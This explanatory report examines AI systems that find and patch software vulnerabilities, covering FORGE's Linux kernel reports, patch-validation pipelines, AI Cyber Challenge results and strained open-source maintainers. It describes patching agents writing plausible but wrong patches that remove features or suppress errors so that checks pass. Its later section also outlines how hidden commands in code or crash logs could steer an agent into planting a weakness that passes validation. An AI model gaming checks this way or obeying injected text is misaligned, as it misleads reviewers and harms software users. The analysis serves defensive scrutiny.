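In October 2026, Kim wrote in *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* about extending FORGE's work from Windows to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and Android phones. This took the team back to open-source code, where Microsoft can't decide alone which fixes to accept.

On 11 November, Cen Zhang (2026) reported in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* that FORGE had used MDASH to investigate the kernel and had sent its maintainers 59 bug reports. These led to 33 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and 38 fixes in the official code. FORGE also demonstrated eight exploits that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain full control of it.

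The 38 fixes are strong evidence because the kernel's maintainers had to accept them. If each fix corresponds to one report, 64% of the reports had led to a fix by then. The other 21 may have been awaiting a decision, so they were not necessarily false alarms. The eight exploits show that at least some of the flaws were dangerous, which a CVE alone does not prove. Kim had said in July that the team's next goal was to generate exploits automatically, partly to measure the severity of flaws and partly to test patches.

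For the kernel as a whole, this was a small addition. Even if all 33 of FORGE's CVEs belonged to one release, they would make up less than 2% of the nearly 2,000 vulnerabilities per release reported in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's leading maintainers, had shared a graph in September showing the steep rise. The Tom's Hardware article describes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", and finding more bugs helps Linux users only if the maintainers have time to deal with them.

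Using Hyenas, its research version of MDASH, FORGE also searched the standard libraries of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent the memory errors common in C. Rust lets programmers bypass its protections in sections marked "unsafe", and other code relies on those sections being correct. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports bugs in the core and standard libraries, including some that could let supposedly safe code cause memory errors. A bug there matters more than one in a single application because many Rust programs use these libraries.

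### Who can use MDASH

Unlike Atlantis, MDASH is proprietary. Microsoft has described its design and results but has not announced a public release of its code or of Hyenas. In May, only Microsoft's teams and a small group of customers could use MDASH. In June, Microsoft (2026) opened an expanded preview to "eligible organizations" and connected MDASH to its Defender security software. Customers can control which employees use MDASH and keep records of those employees' activity. MDASH runs code in isolated environments without internet access.

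Restricting access is defensible, since a system that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking much of Microsoft's evidence. A researcher who doubts a result from Atlantis can rerun the code or test one module separately. Researchers outside the MDASH preview can examine the vulnerabilities and fixes Microsoft publishes, but they can't check how many false alarms came with them or how much the search cost.

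Access also matters for Kim's most optimistic prediction, that defenders may be about to beat attackers for the first time because developers can now find and remove flaws before release. Microsoft can do this with Windows, but a small open-source project without access to MDASH would have to use a public system such as OSS-CRS, pay for the models and find someone to review the results.

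## How far automatic patching can be trusted

A small project that runs OSS-CRS still needs someone to review the output. What the automatic checks prove determines how much of that review they can safely skip.

### What a validated patch proves

OSS-CRS checks a proposed patch in three steps, as Chin and colleagues describe:

1. *Apply and rebuild.* The framework keeps a copy of the project in its fully compiled state. When an agent proposes a change, a separate container restores that copy, applies the change and recompiles what it affects.
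2. *Rerun the proof of vulnerability.* The patched program receives the input that crashed the original, and it must not crash again.
3. *Run the project's tests.* These show whether the change has broken anything that the developers thought to test.

If a patch fails at any step, the agent can revise it and try again. If it passes every step, the program compiles, no longer crashes on one particular input, and the tested features still work.

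An invented example shows how much that leaves out. A photo viewer reserves 64 bytes for a caption but copies as many bytes as the file tells it to. A fuzzer finds a file with a 500-byte caption that crashes the viewer, and an agent adds the third line here:

```c
char caption[64];
int length = read_length(file);
if (length > 64) return ERROR;
memcpy(caption, data, length);
```

The viewer now compiles, rejects the 500-byte caption and passes its tests, all of which use ordinary photos. But the length is an `int`, which can be negative, so an attacker can write a file that gives it as −1. That is less than 64, so it passes the new check. The copying function can't take negative lengths, so it reads −1 as an enormous number and overwrites memory just as before.

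A cruder agent might delete the code that reads captions. That removes the flaw, and the patch passes if no test covers captions, but users lose their captions.

Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes such checks, and "correct" only if it removes the cause of the bug and preserves the program's intended behaviour. The AI Cyber Challenge required correct patches. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on coordinating patching agents, the organisers inspected the submissions by hand after the final.

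### How Atlantis wrote its patches

Kim and colleagues found that their agents often wrote plausible patches that were wrong. Some removed a feature, and others wrapped the faulty code in a large block that suppressed its errors. The team added rules against this to the agents' prompts. Besides running the usual checks, Atlantis automatically checked that each patch changed only source code and left the test harness alone. It could not automatically check whether a patch had removed something users needed.

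The agents worked differently. Martian first located the faulty function, then handed it to a second agent to repair. Vincent first listed properties that the program had to keep, for instance that a pointer must be empty or lead to a valid record. Aider, an existing open-source tool, was included to fix easy bugs that the others overcomplicated.

The results depended heavily on which code the model was given. In one experiment, the team asked Aider 20 times to patch a flaw in Nginx without giving it the definitions of two data structures, and only five patches compiled. When the team included the definitions, 18 of 20 compiled.

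No agent did best on every flaw. The team prepared 22 flaws in C projects after finishing the agents, so nobody could have tuned the agents to them. The best agent wrote plausible patches for 20. Aider, one of the simplest, did so for one of the other two, and together the agents did so for all 22. Patches were also cheap. In an earlier test on 34 flaws from a practice round, the agent that later patched 20 took 3 to 31 minutes per patch and spent $0.08 to $1.14 on models.

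Kim and colleagues had Atlantis submit the first valid patch without waiting to compare it with others, because a stalled agent could otherwise hold up the whole system and because the contest rewarded speed. Both reasons are weaker outside the contest, where a maintainer would usually rather wait an hour for a better patch.

Atlantis also used its patches to recognise duplicates. If an earlier patch stopped a new crash, Atlantis treated both crashes as the same flaw and did not write another patch. This saves work but fails when the earlier patch is crude. A patch that disables a feature stops every crash in that feature, including crashes from flaws that nobody has repaired.

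### How often the patches were wrong

In the final, Atlantis tried to patch 45 flaws. It produced nothing for two of them and submitted 48 patches for the other 43, including several repeat attempts. Six of the 48 failed functional tests that the organisers had hidden from the teams. That left plausible patches for 42 flaws, and the organisers gave credit for 31.

Of the 42 patches, 11 (26%) passed every automatic test and still earned nothing. The organisers did not disclose their reasons and may have refused some patches for something other than a mistake in the code, so they judged at most 26% to be wrong.

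Atlantis still did better than its rivals, according to Kim and colleagues' figures for all seven finalists. The finalists often repaired the same flaws.

| Team | Flaws found | Correct patches | Patches as a share of flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 72% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 59% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | 50% |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 39% |
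| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 7% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A system's share can be low because it wrote few patches rather than because it wrote bad ones. The study by Zhang and colleagues is more useful for judging how often patches are bad. They reviewed patches for the contest's flaws from two other patch generators, abbreviated CC and MR. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers found that 20 of 53 from CC (38%) and 26 of 57 from MR (46%) were wrong. Most of the finalists' systems had lower rates.

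The mistakes were like those in the photo viewer. One patch stopped a crash in code that converts images between colour formats, but it made the colours at the edges wrong because the conversion depends on neighbouring pixels. Other patches treated the length stated in a network packet as already verified.

Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems used at least one of three extra checks: testing a patch against several proofs of vulnerability, fuzzing the patched program, and using a language model to critique the patch. Fuzzing the patched photo viewer could well have turned up the negative length. Even so, Zhang and colleagues describe incorrect patches as "prevalent overall". The models used in the final are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but better models do not make the three basic checks any more complete.

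The OSS-CRS trial provides almost no evidence on whether its patches could have been trusted without human review. It is unclear whether Atlantis or the separate Claude Code component wrote them. People reviewed every patch before the team sent it to maintainers, but Chin and colleagues do not report how many the reviewers rejected or changed. They also do not report whether maintainers used the proposed patches for the three bugs that maintainers had fixed.

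### Where the checks fail altogether

Kim has named several things that language models still do badly, and most of them also undermine the three checks.

A side channel can leak a password through a program's timing without crashing the program, so there may be no crashing input to rerun after the patch. Someone would have to measure the leak before and after patching.

Automatic patches are also harder to trust when the flaw depends on a formal specification. A project's tests seldom cover the whole specification, so a patch can violate it in a new way and still pass.

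Automatic patching fails at the first step on programs without source code, because there is nothing to edit and recompile. The support Kim has planned would help MDASH analyse such programs, but repairing them is a separate problem. A hospital that finds a flaw in a medical device would usually still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

After the contest, Kim also complained that models are slow and expensive. This applies more to finding flaws than to fixing them. Team Atlanta set aside about three-quarters of its model budget for finding them and a quarter for patches, and a patch that costs a dollar is cheap compared with an engineer's time.

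The other risk Kim raised then, that attackers can hide commands in the text a model reads, is more serious for patching. A patching agent reads source code, comments and crash logs, some of which outsiders can influence, and it writes code that may end up in the official version. A hidden command could make the agent write a patch that fixes the reported crash but adds a new weakness elsewhere. That patch would pass all three checks. Atlantis's rule that patches may change only source files would not help, since the weakness would be in a source file. This is a strong reason for a person to read each patch, even if agents make fewer accidental mistakes.

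### Testing patches against exploits

To validate patches better, Kim wants the system to build an exploit for a flaw, write a patch, and then try the exploit against the patched program. An exploit goes further than a proof of vulnerability, which only crashes the program, because it uses the flaw for something an attacker wants, such as taking control of the machine. In the interview with Microsoft, Kim called the result of this test "one of the very objective metrics" of whether a patch is valid.

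A patch that stops a working attack does what users most need, and a system that can write one exploit can often write variations to test the patch further. If the patched photo viewer withstood exploits that used long captions, negative lengths and several file formats, a maintainer would have good reason to trust the patch more.

But many exploits rely on the exact position of data in memory, and almost any change to the code can move that data. An exploit may therefore fail against a patched program that still contains the flaw. To guard against this, the system would have to build new exploits for the patched version, not just replay the old ones. Even then, a failed search shows only that this system didn't find an exploit in the time it had. Exploits also can't show that captions still display properly, so the method can't catch patches that break untested features.

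Testing a patch against an exploit also works only for flaws that the system can exploit. FORGE's work on the Linux kernel led to 38 fixes but only eight demonstrated exploits, so most of those fixes probably could not have been tested this way.

### The people who have to review the fixes

Maintainers were short of time before AI systems began to send them patches. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for bug reports, hoping to remove the incentive to submit AI-written junk. The project also stopped receiving reports through the HackerOne platform, but returned a month later because email and GitHub had worked less well. It still pays no bounties.

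The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video-processing library, had the opposite problem. Google sent them valid bug reports without patches, which left them to write the fixes themselves. According to Chin and colleagues, the maintainers called these reports "CVE slop".

Open-source projects now get far more security reports than they used to. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three a week, and said that some now get hundreds at once. Many of the people who send them can't answer a maintainer's questions. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* counts 88,601 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 29 October, 125% more than by the same date in 2025. The people who deal with the ones in open-source projects are mostly unpaid volunteers.

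The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October, following a similar break at curl. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that no emergency came up in those weeks. The foundation still published 34 vulnerabilities in September, its highest monthly total.

GitHub and Microsoft tried to take over some of this work in a pilot with MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 5% of the findings became reports. Many of the rest were probably duplicates, so they were not necessarily false.

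The results come from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Microsoft's security models did the first scan, GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates, and seven researchers from Kim's FORGE Labs confirmed each flaw by hand and developed a fix. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. Most users install releases, so they were then protected against about one flaw in seven.

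The researchers spent an average of about two days per project on manual checks. Across six projects, that is about 12 working days if one person checked each project, or 84 if all seven researchers worked on every one, which is between one and seven hours per report. An agent can write a patch in minutes for about a dollar, so the demand on people's time is now by far the larger burden. The pilot shifted that burden from volunteers to Microsoft's staff. An ImageMagick maintainer said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to understand a security report before starting on a fix, and that reports with checked suggestions were much quicker to handle. A Netty maintainer still described fixing as the bottleneck, because it depends on the maintainers' limited time.

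Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic called itself "bottlenecked on our human capacity". At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years, and the models keep finding more.

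Its answer was a service that sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Stenberg's experience with curl suggests why. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had examined 34 of the 45 reports curl received from Anthropic, and that 19 of those 34 (56%) were not vulnerabilities.

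Poireault also reports a count of flaws in Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as sent to maintainers, so about 4% of the flaws that reached maintainers had a recorded fix, compared with 56% in the GitHub pilot. The comparison favors the pilot, which worked closely with six projects that already had support from a GitHub fund. Anthropic had also added most of its findings to the ledger since September, and some fixes may be missing from it. Still, the size of the gap fits GitHub's argument that maintainers act faster on a few checked reports with fixes than on many reports without them.

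Anthropic, however, says that maintainers used to receive mostly junk from language models but now receive high-quality reports, and links to a message on a Linux kernel mailing list as an example. The kernel fixes that followed FORGE's reports also show that busy maintainers will act on good ones. In both examples, people had checked the reports or written them up carefully, so the evidence supports using AI to help reviewers more than to replace them.

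### Can defenders win?

Kim's forecast that defenders may soon beat attackers is most convincing for a company like Microsoft, which pays people to review its patches. Its engineers have a chance to notice a wrong patch before the program is released.

The forecast is less convincing for software that is already in use. An attacker needs one flaw and one exploit, and knows at once whether the exploit works, whereas a defender needs a correct patch, a maintainer to accept it, a release that includes it and users who install it. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use it against everyone who has not yet updated. AI has made it much faster to produce a correct patch, but has helped far less with getting the patch accepted, released and installed.

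So far, attackers do not seem to have gained much from the backlog. Garrity found that almost none of the published vulnerabilities from Anthropic's project were being exploited. That gives defenders some time, but whether Kim's forecast comes true for open-source software depends on how many people are available to check and release the fixes.
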